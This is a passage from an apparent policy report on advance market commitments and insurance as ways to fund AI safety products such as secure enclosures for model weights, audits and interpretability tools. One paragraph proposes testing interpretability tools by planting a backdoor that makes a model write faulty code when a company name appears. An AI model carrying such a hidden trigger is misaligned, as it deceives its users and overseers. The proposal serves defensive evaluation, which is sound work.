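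Kremer and colleagues reply that the price shouldn't be compared with the cost of making a dose, because a company also has to pay for its factory and may worry that richer countries will demand the same low price. If the sponsor offers too much, it wastes some money, but if it offers too little, companies may refuse and children die. Kremer and colleagues estimate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was more than a 1.5% risk that companies would refuse the lower price.

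That figure assumes that Gavi would otherwise have spent the savings on health programmes costing $1,638 per year of healthy life. If it could have bought a year for $150, the risk of refusal would have to exceed 25% to justify the higher price. The $150 assumption is probably closer, because the pneumococcal vaccine cost about $83 per year of healthy life at the initial prices, and Gavi buys other vaccines too. So the 1.5% figure overstates the case for paying $3.50, though a 25% risk of refusal at $2 seems plausible.

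Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, partly because both were still supplying the vaccine after prices fell to around $3. This is weak evidence, because the companies had already built their factories by then, and the theory of hold-up predicts that they would go on selling at any price above their running costs. Their continued supply doesn't show that they would have built the factories for $2.90 a dose.

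Some lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more a dose outside the scheme, but that comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because drug companies often charge Gavi much less than other customers. Gavi had never bought a pneumococcal vaccine before, so the evaluators had no earlier Gavi price to compare.

The criticism about competition is stronger. The evaluators for Gavi note that a company's subsidy depended on how many doses it promised, not on its price. When the Serum Institute finally entered the market, its $2 price was 31% below the previous lowest. SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) still lists $2 a dose as the price of the cheaper children's vaccine.

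Holding money back for later entrants may have helped to attract the Serum Institute, which also received grants to develop its vaccine. But it leaves the sponsor with less to offer the first supplier. This is a reasonable trade-off when two companies are nearly ready to sell, but it could be a serious mistake when no product exists and the sponsor needs somebody to take the first risk.

### Advance purchase agreements and prizes

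The United States used advance purchase agreements in Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators licensed or authorised the vaccine, with an option to buy more. Pfizer bore the risk that its vaccine would fail. Kremer and colleagues compare the deal to the strict contract described above, because it paid for a set quantity. Other Warp Speed contracts were structured very differently.

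An agreement with a named supplier can give that supplier a stronger incentive than an open offer. If five equally good companies compete for a $2 billion commitment that only one can win, each can expect $400 million on average. A company with its own $2 billion contract receives the full amount if it succeeds. But the government has to choose the right company, or sign several contracts in case some fail. This is easier when a few firms already have promising candidates, as they did in 2020, than when the best idea may come from an unknown firm.

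A two-dose course of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine cost $40. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates that early capacity to make COVID-19 vaccines was worth $5,800 per course to the world, so even a much higher price could have been good value.

The name of a scheme doesn't always show which kind it is. Gavi's COVAX programme included what it called an AMC for COVID-19 vaccines, but it made deals with individual manufacturers instead of offering the same terms to the whole market.

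Like an AMC, a prize can be open to anyone, but it pays for meeting a specification whether or not anybody buys the product. In the $60 million example, a $60 million prize would cover the cost of the real vaccine, but it would also go to a worthless vaccine that met the specification. The winner also doesn't have to build a factory or charge a low price unless the rules require it.

A prize can reward a discovery that has no units to sell. The Center for Global Development describes a proposed prize of $30 million to $50 million for showing that an existing drug works against a neglected disease. Any company could then make the drug, so the discoverer would struggle to earn much from selling it. A subsidy per dose might go to the cheapest manufacturer instead.

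Sponsors can combine a lump-sum payment with a payment for each unit. Gavi's newer scheme for African vaccine makers pays a company $10 million to $25 million when it reaches a production milestone, then adds 30 to 50 cents for each dose. The milestone payment helps with the cost of starting production, and the per-dose payment gives the company a reason to continue.

Only a handful of AMCs have followed the pneumococcal commitment, including Frontier, a $1.8 billion promise to buy carbon removal. They are expensive and slow to design, and few institutions can run them. The Center for Global Development proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money, standardise the contracts and arrange independent checks on the products. The person who wrote the proposal runs a group that designs such schemes, so has an interest in seeing more of them. But a shared institution could make smaller commitments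 practical, since a sponsor offering $12 million for water sensors can hardly justify setting up its own trust fund.

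## Advance purchase commitments for AI safety

The British government has made an advance market commitment to buy computing power for AI, which is a rare chance to see how the mechanism works for a technology that changes quickly. Nobody appears to have made a similar commitment for AI safety products, although several people have proposed one.

### Britain's promise to buy chips

In November 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee by letter that the government would spend up to £100 million on new AI chips for public supercomputers, once the companies developing them reached a performance benchmark and passed due diligence (*New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth*, 2025).

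In June 2026, the UK government raised the sum to £150 million and specified inference chips, which run AI models that have already been trained. Its *A decisive shift to power British AI* says the hardware must outperform the current state of the art. The government does not appear to have published figures for the speed or energy use this would require.

The word "current" matters because the chips will not be in use until early 2028, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). If it means the best chip of June 2026, a start-up knows what it has to beat, but the government could end up with outdated hardware. If it means the best chip at delivery, the start-up could meet its own targets and still fail because Nvidia had released something better. A sponsor of AI safety products would face the same choice, because attackers could develop better methods before the product is delivered.

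DSIT planned to award the money in the summer of 2026. The contracts came in December, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) named three suppliers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, with contracts worth £146.8 million in total. Now that nearly all the money is promised to named companies, the scheme has come to resemble a set of advance purchase agreements. A fourth company with a better chip would have to compete for another £250 million that the government plans to spend later on specialised hardware.

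All three suppliers are British, although Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* pointed out in June that the government had not guaranteed this. The government's venture fund has invested in two of them, Fractile and OLIX, so the state part-owns companies it is buying from, which is a good reason to have somebody independent test the chips.

It is hard to tell how much private investment the promise attracted. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026, six months after the government announced the scheme but before the company had a contract. The prospect of a government order may have encouraged investors, or they may have invested only because they thought the chip was good.

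Safety researchers will benefit somewhat, because the AI Security Institute should be able to use the new machines. But the government supports hardware security mainly through research funding. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £18 million for it, about an eighth of the chip commitment, with no promise to buy what the researchers produce. The plan also notes that public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance. The government could do so in the £250 million purchase still to come, for instance by requiring chips that keep a model's weights encrypted in memory. That would probably be the quickest way to make the existing scheme improve safety.

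### Proposals for AI safety

Britain has come closest to buying safety products in advance through its competition for safe AI agents, in which the government pays only for development and trials. The AI Security Institute (2025) has offered smaller sums through its Challenge Fund, which advertised research grants of £50,000 to £200,000.

In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon suggested that the US government use advance market commitments where it can define clear technical milestones, such as for a secure computing cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The memo covers the idea in only one sentence and gives no budget or specification.

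Other proposals appeared on online forums in 2026. In one, donors would top up the price that AI developers pay for interpretability tools, audits and secure computing. If a tool cost $100 per use, for example, a developer might pay $20 and a donor $80, up to a fixed total. This would help a supplier find its first customers. But a developer could run the tool thousands of times on unimportant models, and the donor would pay $80 each time. The donor would have to restrict the subsidy to models that matter, or pay for each model examined instead of each use.

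A more ambitious proposal was to offer very large payments, perhaps over $1 billion, for outcomes that experts had valued beforehand. One such outcome might be a cheap security measure that cuts the risk of theft of model weights by a set percentage, as judged by independent forecasters. The advantage is that the sponsor would not need to know which kind of measure would work. But nobody can observe the risk itself. If forecasters thought the annual chance of a theft had fallen from 10% to 8%, a theft the following year, or a year without one, would do little to show whether they were right. A supplier with $1 billion at stake would also have good reason to spend heavily on persuading the forecasters.

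A reader's comment on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, mentions a group considering a commitment for "AI safety credits". It does not explain what one credit would represent, and defining that is the difficult part.

Specialists in this kind of funding have focused on other problems. The Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs pull mechanisms, has a list of projects worth $10 billion to $12 billion, which the Center for Global Development describes in a series for donors enriched by the AI boom. As of August 2026, the list included nothing on AI safety. More than four-fifths of the money would go to broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal COVID-19 vaccine, and another $700 million to a vaccine that reduces methane from livestock. A sponsor can test most of these products in a trial and count the results, but few AI safety products can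 be evaluated this way.

### Frontier and the invisible tonne

Frontier, the carbon-removal commitment led by the payments company Stripe, is a closer model for AI safety than the pneumococcal vaccine commitment. A company that pays someone to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air receives nothing it can inspect, so it relies on a measurement, much as an airline relies on an audit of its AI agent.

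Frontier started in 2022 with a $925 million commitment, when buyers had spent only about $30 million in total on carbon removal, according to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. The commitment has since almost doubled. Frontier prepays young companies, typically about $500,000, for a small quantity of carbon removal that they may never deliver. It gives more established companies an offtake contract, which binds it to buy a set quantity at a set price if they deliver it.

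Frontier loses its prepayment if a start-up fails. Under an offtake contract, it pays only on delivery, so the supplier has to find its own money until then, although it can show the contract to a lender. Frontier's first offtake contract, signed in 2023, promised Charm Industrial $53 million for removing 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030, or about $473 a tonne. Charm makes oil from plant waste and pumps it underground.

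Charm can weigh the oil and test how much carbon it contains. Other methods are harder to measure. Lithos, which got a $57 million contract later that year, spreads crushed rock on farmland, where it slowly reacts with carbon dioxide. The reaction depends on the soil and the rain, so the buyer and seller have to agree on how to estimate the tonnes removed from a limited number of soil samples. Some AI safety products are easy to measure, like Charm's oil. For example, a tester either breaks into a locked enclosure or doesn't. A tool for detecting deception in a model is harder to measure, like the effect of crushed rock, and it has no agreed unit comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

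By 2025, suppliers of permanent carbon removal had delivered only a few per cent of the tonnes they had sold to Frontier and all other buyers. This doesn't mean that the suppliers have failed, because many contracts still have years to run. But a sponsor can learn very little about its success from the value of the contracts it has signed.

The market is also concentrated. By 2025, Microsoft had bought well over half of all permanent carbon removal sold, and a few large projects accounted for much of the supply. If Microsoft stopped buying, many suppliers would struggle to replace it. A market for protecting frontier models would be similarly concentrated from the start, with perhaps five important customers.

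Frontier is meant to last until a larger market develops, and it campaigns for policies that would create one after 2030. A sponsor of AI audits could similarly rely on laws such as the Illinois audit requirement to create a larger market. Unlike securely stored carbon, which stays underground, a defence that stops thieves this year may not stop them in two years, so a sponsor of security products would have to keep testing what it had already bought.

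### Which products suit a commitment

A sponsor should ask whether it can specify success, whether anyone will buy the product after the subsidy ends, and whether developers would make it themselves anyway. The table applies these questions to five products. The answers are judgments and could change quickly.

| Product | Can the sponsor specify success? | Who would buy it later? | Would developers make it anyway? | Most suitable support |
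|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware for model weights | Mostly, by having testers try to steal a planted file | Frontier developers and governments | Only in part, especially against state-backed thieves | Advance commitment |
| Audits of frontier developers | The access and the hours, but not the quality of judgment | Developers, where a law or contract requires audits | No, because outsiders want an independent view | Legal requirements |
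| Interpretability tools | For narrow tasks, such as finding a planted flaw | Developers and auditors | Often | Grants and small prizes |
| Monitoring for business agents | Yes, for common faults | Many deployers | Yes | Ordinary purchasing |
| Training methods that prevent deception | Not yet | Few, because rivals can copy a published method | To some extent | Grants |

Advance purchase commitments are most useful when customers would cover the cost of making each unit but not the cost of developing the first one. Hardware that protects model weights may be one example. A product with plenty of future customers usually doesn't need a commitment, because start-ups can see the demand themselves, while a product that nobody will ever pay for needs permanent support.

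Interpretability tools are a harder case. A sponsor could train a model to write faulty code whenever a particular company's name appears, then pay for any tool that discovers the flaw without being told about it. The result would be easy to score, but a planted flaw may be much easier to find than one that arises naturally in training, so a tool could win the money and still be of little use. A prize of a few hundred thousand dollars would be a sensible way to test whether success on planted flaws predicts success on real ones. A $500 million commitment would be premature until someone had shown that it does.

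A sponsor could subsidise the first 50 audits that meet a published standard, which would help new firms recruit and train staff. But most of the cost of an audit is skilled people's time, which recurs with every audit, rather than a large development cost that a company recovers over thousands of sales. AI developers would therefore face nearly the full cost again when the subsidy ended. So a temporary commitment makes sense for audits mainly as preparation for a law that will require them.

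### A design for protecting model weights

Suppose a government wants an enclosure for server racks that stops thieves from copying a frontier model's weights, even if they have bribed an employee. The enclosure would cost $60 million to develop, with a 60% chance of success, and then $10,000 per rack to make. Five AI developers each have 800 suitable racks, and each thinks an enclosure is worth $20,000 per rack to its own business, because it would lose customers after a theft. These figures are invented, and a real sponsor would need to consult engineers and developers to set its own.

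Without a commitment, the supplier could charge at most $20,000. If the enclosure worked, it would earn $10,000 on each of 4,000 racks, or $40 million. Allowing for the risk of failure, it could expect $24 million from an investment of $60 million, so it wouldn't start. If the developers bargained the price down, it could expect even less.

The government could offer these terms instead:

| Term | Illustrative choice |
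|---|---|
| Fund | $100 million, held by a third party |
| Subsidy | $25,000 per rack for the first 4,000 racks |
| Buyer's share | At least $15,000 per rack from the developer's own money |
| Specification | Testers cannot extract a planted file, and the enclosure slows the model by no more than 5% |
| Tester | Two independent laboratories, chosen and paid by the government |
| Later price | No more than $15,000 per rack after the fund is empty |

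The supplier would now receive $40,000 per rack and keep $30,000 after production costs. Selling all 4,000 would bring in $120 million, so with a 60% chance of success it could expect $72 million, enough to justify the investment. In general, the supplier will go ahead if

p × N × (b + s − c) > R

where p is the chance of success, N the number of racks, b the buyer's share, s the subsidy, c the cost of making an enclosure and R the cost of development. On these terms, a company would invest if it thought its chance of success was better than 50%.

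The later price of $15,000 is above the $10,000 it costs to make an enclosure and below the $20,000 it is worth to a developer, so both sides have a reason to keep trading without the subsidy. If an enclosure cost $30,000 to make, sales would stop when the fund ran out, unless a law or a government contract required developers to keep buying. The commitment can repay a one-off development cost, but it can't make developers value preventing harm to other people.

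The government could test an enclosure by storing in it a file of random numbers as large as a real model's weights. The laboratories would have 90 days and a fixed budget to get any substantial part of the file out, attacking both from outside and with the access of a corrupt administrator. Nobody could guess the random numbers, so a laboratory that produced part of the file would have proved that the enclosure leaks. A bonus for each successful theft would make the laboratories less inclined to go easy on the supplier. The government would have to pay for the tests even if every enclosure failed, so the full cost would be somewhat over $100 million.

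Like the copayment for vaccines, the buyer's share screens out useless products only if developers really pay it. A supplier could secretly refund the developer's $15,000 and still make $15,000 per rack from the subsidy. The contract would need to ban refunds, and the government would need to be able to inspect both companies' accounts. The contract should also exclude sales between a developer and its own subsidiary, because the developer would be paying its share to itself.

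The government might want to keep some of the fund for a second supplier, as UNICEF did with pneumococcal vaccines. But reserving even a quarter of the racks would reduce the first supplier's expected income from subsidised sales to $54 million, less than the cost of development. A $20 million research grant would solve this by reducing the amount the supplier had to risk to $40 million. Combining a grant with a commitment can therefore allow competition, although the government loses the grant if the enclosure fails.

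Whether $100 million is a good price depends mainly on how much a theft would harm outsiders. If it would cost them $2 billion, as in the earlier example of a stolen model, the enclosures would have to lower the chance of theft by five percentage points over their lifetime for the subsidy to pay for itself. That seems plausible if the enclosures block the easiest route to the weights. It is much less plausible if thieves could hack the developer's offices, where staff work with unprotected copies. The government should find out how developers store their weights before it commits to a purchase.

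### Tests that suppliers can game

A skilled supplier might design an enclosure to resist the published attacks without fixing other weaknesses. Secret tests would help, but they would create a risk for the supplier that they don't create in an ordinary audit. A company about to invest $60 million wants to know what it has to achieve, and the government could avoid paying by inventing a new attack at the last minute.

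A reasonable compromise is to publish the limits on the attack but not the attack itself. The contract could allow the laboratories up to $2 million of equipment, 90 days and one administrator's password, and let them try anything within those limits. The supplier would know how strong its enclosure had to be, and an arbitrator could check whether the laboratories had exceeded the limits.

Such limits would not establish whether an interpretability tool accurately showed a model's reasoning. An expert panel could decide, but suppliers and investors would have to trust its judgment years in advance. Sponsors with a record of paying fairly might earn that trust for modest prizes. For a commitment of hundreds of millions of dollars, a sponsor would do better to pay for a narrower result.

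### Specifications that age and tasks that become cheap

An enclosure designed in 2027 for one kind of rack might not fit the racks of 2029, and attackers will have found new methods by then. The government could reduce this risk by requiring only that the file stay inside, and leaving the size and design to the supplier.

The government could also hold back part of the subsidy until the enclosure has survived a second round of attacks a year later. Suppose the supplier gets $15,000 per rack at delivery and the other $10,000 after the new test, which it has an 80% chance of passing. Its expected income falls from $72 million to about $67 million, which still covers the $60 million investment. The supplier has a reason to keep improving the enclosure, and the government saves $40 million if the protection doesn't last. But a supplier can take on only so much of this risk. If its chance of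 passing the second test were only 40%, it could expect less than $58 million and wouldn't invest.

Fast progress could also make a commitment far too generous. A year after the government fixed its terms, AI might help engineers design the enclosure for $10 million instead of $60 million. The supplier would then make $110 million if it sold enclosures for every rack. The government would still get the protection it wanted at a price it had thought worthwhile, but it would waste money that might have bought several other safety products.

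Companies that expect costs to fall may also wait before they start. A subsidy that shrinks over time deals with both problems. For example, the government could pay $25,000 per rack for an enclosure that passes within two years and $5,000 less for each year of delay after that. But a slower company with a better design might give up.

This objection is strongest for software. AI systems are best at tasks with a clear score that they can repeatedly try to improve, and sponsors can most easily write contracts for those same tasks. If a sponsor promised $100 million for software with a precise specification, an AI system might be able to write it for a few thousand dollars before the deadline. Small prizes with short deadlines would be safer. The objection is weaker for hardware, because someone still has to manufacture it, install it and test it against physical attacks such as drilling.

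The same physical work makes hardware slow to deliver. Britain announced its chip commitment in November 2025 and expects to have the chips running in early 2028, more than two years later, even though its suppliers already had designs and large private investments. On that timetable, secure enclosures bought through a commitment announced in January 2027 would protect their first models in about spring 2029. Anyone who expects the most dangerous thefts before then should put more weight on security that developers can buy today. A sponsor could still begin with a smaller commitment for existing components, such as tamper-evident seals, and use the results to write the specification for the enclosure.

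## How insurance can lead firms to buy safety

Insurers gain when their customers have fewer losses, so they can create demand for safety products already on sale without anyone first putting $100 million into a fund. But insurance can also make customers careless because someone else will bear the loss (moral hazard). Scholars disagree about which effect is usually larger. Fire and car insurers have a fairly good record of making people safer, while cyber insurers, whose business most resembles AI insurance, have a much weaker one.

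### From expected loss to a discount

Suppose the airline with the AI booking agent wants insurance in case the agent leaks customer data. The insurer estimates a 4% chance each year of a leak that would cost $5 million, so it expects to pay $200,000 a year on average. It then adds a loading, a percentage that covers its running costs, its profit and the capital it has to hold for bad years:

premium = probability × insured loss × (1 + loading)

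With a loading of 30%, the premium is $260,000.

Monitoring software that costs $60,000 a year would halve the chance of a leak. If the insurer believes this, it can halve the premium, which saves the airline $130,000. In general, a discount can cover the cost of a safeguard when

(p₀ − p₁) × L × (1 + m) > C

where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of a loss without and with the safeguard, L is the insured loss, m is the loading and C is the yearly cost of the safeguard. Here the airline buys the software and ends up $70,000 better off. But if the insurer passes on only a fifth of the saving, the discount is $26,000, and the airline needs some other reason to buy. A deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer has to pay, can help to provide one.

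The insurer could instead refuse to cover the airline unless it uses the software. This suits a safeguard that the insurer trusts but can't price accurately. It can also give the airline a stronger reason to buy than a discount would. If the airline's bank insists on insurance, the airline might pay $300,000 for software rather than go without cover. But the condition fails if a rival insurer offers the same cover without requiring the software.

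The insurer also has to check that the airline uses the software. Inspecting 1,000 customers at $5,000 each would cost $5 million. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe a cheaper method in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Insurers often accept what customers write on their application forms, investigate only those who later make a claim, and refuse to pay anyone who lied. If 20 of the 1,000 customers made claims, inspecting them would cost $100,000.

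This discourages lying but does little about honest mistakes. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts. The insurer also checks after the harm has happened, and if it then refuses to pay, victims may have to pursue a company that can't afford to compensate them.

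Timing also weakens the incentive, because cyber insurers can usually give discounts only when they write or renew a policy, according to Mauro and Grossman (2025) in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*. A company that buys a safeguard in February may therefore save nothing until its policy renews in December. Mauro and Grossman, whose work was funded by the insurer Coalition, suggest bundling insurance with security services so that a customer could earn a rebate during the year.

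### When the policy covers a fraction of the harm

Insurers cap what they pay under a policy, and the cap can be far below the harm that a safeguard would prevent. Suppose a safeguard at an AI developer would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%, which is worth $10 million a year to society. If the policy limit is $50 million, the insurer's expected claims fall only from $1 million to $500,000. With a 30% loading, the premium falls by $650,000.

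If the safeguard costs $3 million a year, society would gain a net $7 million a year, but the discount would pay for less than a quarter of the cost. The developer's decision depends on who would bear the other $950 million. A rich developer that was legally liable for all of it would save another $9.5 million a year on average, so it should buy the safeguard with or without insurance. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would save it only another $1 million a year on average, and it wouldn't buy it. If nobody could trace the harm to the developer, the safeguard would save neither the developer nor its insurer any money.

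The policy limit would have to be about $231 million for the discount alone to cover the cost of the safeguard. At that limit, the start-up would pay a premium of $6 million a year without the safeguard and $3 million with it. A start-up that can lose at most $100 million probably wouldn't choose to pay that much, so insurance is unlikely to solve this problem as long as companies decide for themselves how much to buy.

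### The net regulatory effect

Even a generous discount may only offset the moral hazard that insurance created. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for the reduction in harm that remains after subtracting moral hazard. Suppose 1,000 uninsured factories have 20 serious accidents a year, and insurance makes their managers less careful, which raises the number to 26. If the insurers' inspections then reduce accidents to 15, the net regulatory effect is five accidents prevented, not 11. If the inspections reduce accidents only to 23, the factories would have been safer without insurance.

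Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that runs the AIUC-1 standard and would gain from a larger AI insurance market, though AIUC did not fund the research. The framework starts with what leads companies to take too little care, because insurance could only make things worse if they were already taking the right amount. The table gives the main causes, what an insurer might do about them and some obvious limits.

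| Why a company takes too little care | How insurance might help | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| It could cause more harm than it could ever pay for | Premiums charge it in advance for harm it couldn't pay for later | It has little reason to buy the insurance |
| Rivals would copy its safety research | An insurer that covers several rivals can pay for the research once | Other insurers can copy it too |
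| One firm's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | An insurer can hold all its customers to the same standard | Reckless firms may stay uninsured |
| Managers ignore rare disasters, or expect to leave before one happens | Premiums turn a remote loss into a bill this year | Insurers can also overlook a new risk |
| It expects the government to rescue it | Private insurers take on part of the loss | The government may still pay the rest |

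Trout expects insurance to have the most potential where accidents are rare and very large, and where the victims never dealt with the company. Such victims can't punish the company for selling an unsafe product the way its customers can. The argument is persuasive, but these are the risks that insurers most want to avoid. Trout accepts that insurers won't provide enough cover for AI catastrophes without government intervention.

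How much of this potential insurers realise depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Large policies get more attention because an inspection costs roughly the same whatever the policy's size. Suppose a $50,000 inspection would cut the annual chance of a total loss by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save the insurer $100,000 a year on a $100 million policy but only $1,000 on a $1 million policy, so the insurer would send the smaller customer a questionnaire instead. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million receive a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

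Specialist insurers tend to be better at preventing losses than general ones because they know the industry. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do better still because the customers keep the savings. Risks that take decades to appear are much harder to manage. By the time workers fell ill from asbestos, their employer might have closed, and the insurer could no longer change the employer's behaviour by raising the premium.

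The evidence Trout collects broadly fits this account. Insurance seems to have reduced very damaging pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but to have had little benefit for small, frequent pollution, or even to have made it worse. In an American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. The drivers who volunteered were already safer than average, so the study is weaker evidence of how monitoring would affect reckless drivers. Optional monitoring by an AI insurer might similarly attract the developers who need it least.

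### Fire codes, crash tests and factory inspectors

The case for insurers as regulators rests largely on historical examples. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers are sometimes better than governments at judging which precautions are worth their cost. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money or customers, whereas an official loses nothing by demanding too many precautions.

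*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recounts how fire insurers encouraged builders to use brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment when Philadelphia grew rapidly in the 1700s. A fireproof house also protects the neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay extra for their benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street has more reason to pay, because one brick wall may save it from claims on several houses.

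Electricity brought new fire risks, and insurers paid for tests and standards for electrical equipment. They backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894. Its UL mark, which still appears on electrical goods, let shopkeepers buy safe lamps without understanding the wiring.

Car insurers pay for an institute that crashes new cars and publishes safety ratings, and they lobbied for laws requiring airbags. They also offered discounts, often 20%, for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Lojack discourages thieves from stealing any car, since they can't tell which ones have it. A driver who installs it gets little of that benefit, but an insurer with many customers in the same city gets much more.

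An AI insurer could gain in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of its customers use the same model, and a $200,000 investigation would find a flaw that costs them an average of $1,000 each a year. No customer would pay for the investigation, but the insurer would save up to $1 million a year.

These examples show that insurers can develop good safety standards, but not how many lives the standards saved. Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90% over the 20th century, but roads, cars, medicine and traffic laws all changed too. Trout also cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Insurers helped to create lasting demand for airbags by persuading the government to make them compulsory, which is a different method from offering a discount.

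The evidence from factories is somewhat better. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault, mostly in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers to the factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery could explain part of this, but Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on an employer's own past claims. The effect was clearest in large firms, which have enough injuries for a premium to reflect their safety record.

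### The sceptics' objections

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think that enthusiasts give insurers too much credit, because most of what insurers do merely limits the damage from moral hazard. For example, suppose a company faces a 2% yearly chance of a $40 million loss, and a $300,000 safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the company an average of $400,000 a year, so the company buys it. With full insurance at a price that ignores the safeguard, the company saves nothing by buying it, so it stops. If the insurer then offers a discount that reflects the lower risk, the company buys the safeguard again, but the world is no safer than it was without insurance.

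Trout agrees that this happens but replies that many companies aren't taking enough care to begin with. The start-up with $100 million in assets wouldn't buy the $3 million safeguard even if it had no insurance. The objection is therefore stronger for rich companies that face moderate losses than for companies that could cause far more harm than they could pay for.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention. If one insurer spends $1 million teaching its customers to avoid accidents, a rival that spent nothing can win those safer customers with a lower premium. An insurer may even earn less once its customers become safer. In the example with the $50 million limit, the safeguard saves the insurer $500,000 in claims until the policy is renewed. The premium then falls, and the portion covering costs and profit drops from $300,000 to $150,000. The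 insurer can still profit from the safeguard if lower premiums attract enough new customers.

A single insurer, or a group that shares its research, avoids some of these problems. This helps to explain why car insurers fund crash tests together. But a monopoly insurer might charge too much or resist new standards that would make its customers easier to sue. Even the sceptics accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective.

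### What cyber insurance did

In 1997 the insurer AIG started selling a cyber insurance policy that covered up to $250,000 in legal costs, mainly from stolen credit card data. According to Mauro and Grossman, AIG cut the yearly premium from $2,500 to $1,875 for websites that passed an outside security audit. Insurance is meant to encourage safety through discounts like this, but $625 a year would pay for very little security work. Hopes for cyber insurance were still high in 2001, when the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that a company's premium would soon depend on which brand of firewall it used.

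The cyber insurance market grew up around data breaches. A California law passed in 2002 made companies report thefts of personal information, and their customers began to sue. Insurers offered to pay the legal bills. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to expand the market. It hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked and offer discounts to customers who adopted them.

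Schwarcz and Wolff say this mostly didn't happen. (Schwarcz is also one of the sceptics above.) They found that insurers relied on long questionnaires and mostly set prices by a company's revenue and industry. Proper technical assessments were expensive, and insurers competing in a fast-growing market tended to skip them. Customers therefore learned that better security would hardly change their premiums. A study of cyber policies quoted in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017) similarly found that many used a flat rate and only the more sophisticated ones took account of security practices.

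Competition made careful insurers less effective. Woods explains in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that applicants and their brokers looked for the insurers with the lowest standards and prices. An insurer that knew which defences mattered could not insist on them, because the customer would go elsewhere. Careful auditors face much the same problem.

A surge in ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and insurers raised premiums sharply. Because most of them had lost money, they could now demand better security without losing every customer to a rival. Trout says insurers have since agreed on a few requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches laptops and servers for attacks. They have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. These changes created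 business for the companies that sell these tools, and they are the best evidence that insurers can get firms to adopt a security product.

### Whether losses fell

It is much harder to show that these requirements reduced harm. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that the median loss from a cyber incident rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. The average loss in the costliest tenth of incidents passed $28 million in 2024, almost five times the 2008 figure. But these figures include uninsured companies, and losses might have risen even faster without insurance. Over the same period, criminals became better organised and businesses became more dependent on computers.

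Insurers' finances look healthier. Trout reports that American cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was 32.4% in 2017 despite two huge attacks that year. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then returned to about its earlier level. Trout blames the rise mostly on the pandemic, when millions suddenly began working from home, while Schwarcz and Wolff think it shows how little insurers understood ransomware.

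Neither explanation shows whether customers became safer. An insurer that pays $70 million in claims out of $100 million in premiums has a loss ratio of 70%. If it raises premiums to $175 million and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 40% even if it has prevented no attacks. Insurers also limited their losses by excluding some of the largest risks. Trout offers the figures as evidence that insurers can price cyber risk overall, and they support that narrower claim fairly well.

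Adoption of multi-factor authentication is also incomplete. Six American data breaches in 2024 had at least 100 million victims each, and the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, judged that multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of them. So the product probably works, but some very large organisations still hadn't installed it everywhere years after insurers began asking for it. Comparing similar companies before and after some of them had to adopt it to get insurance would give much better evidence of what insurers achieved.

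Small companies have been the hardest to reach. About 80% of large corporations have cyber insurance, but only 10% of small and medium-sized ones do, according to an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that Mauro and Grossman cite, so even a perfect requirement from insurers would miss most smaller firms. Smaller firms that do have insurance often ignore their insurer's security advice, partly because they fear that admitting a weakness will raise their premium. Pain and Romanosky, who wrote their report for an association of insurance companies, believe that insurers have improved customers' security, but concede that insurers have yet to fulfil their promise of driving continuous improvement.

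In some cases, insurers have reduced their costs in ways that made companies less safe. After a cyberattack, some insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a written report could help people sue it. The insurer may pay less in damages, but the company doesn't learn how the attackers got in.

### Why fire and cyber insurance turned out differently

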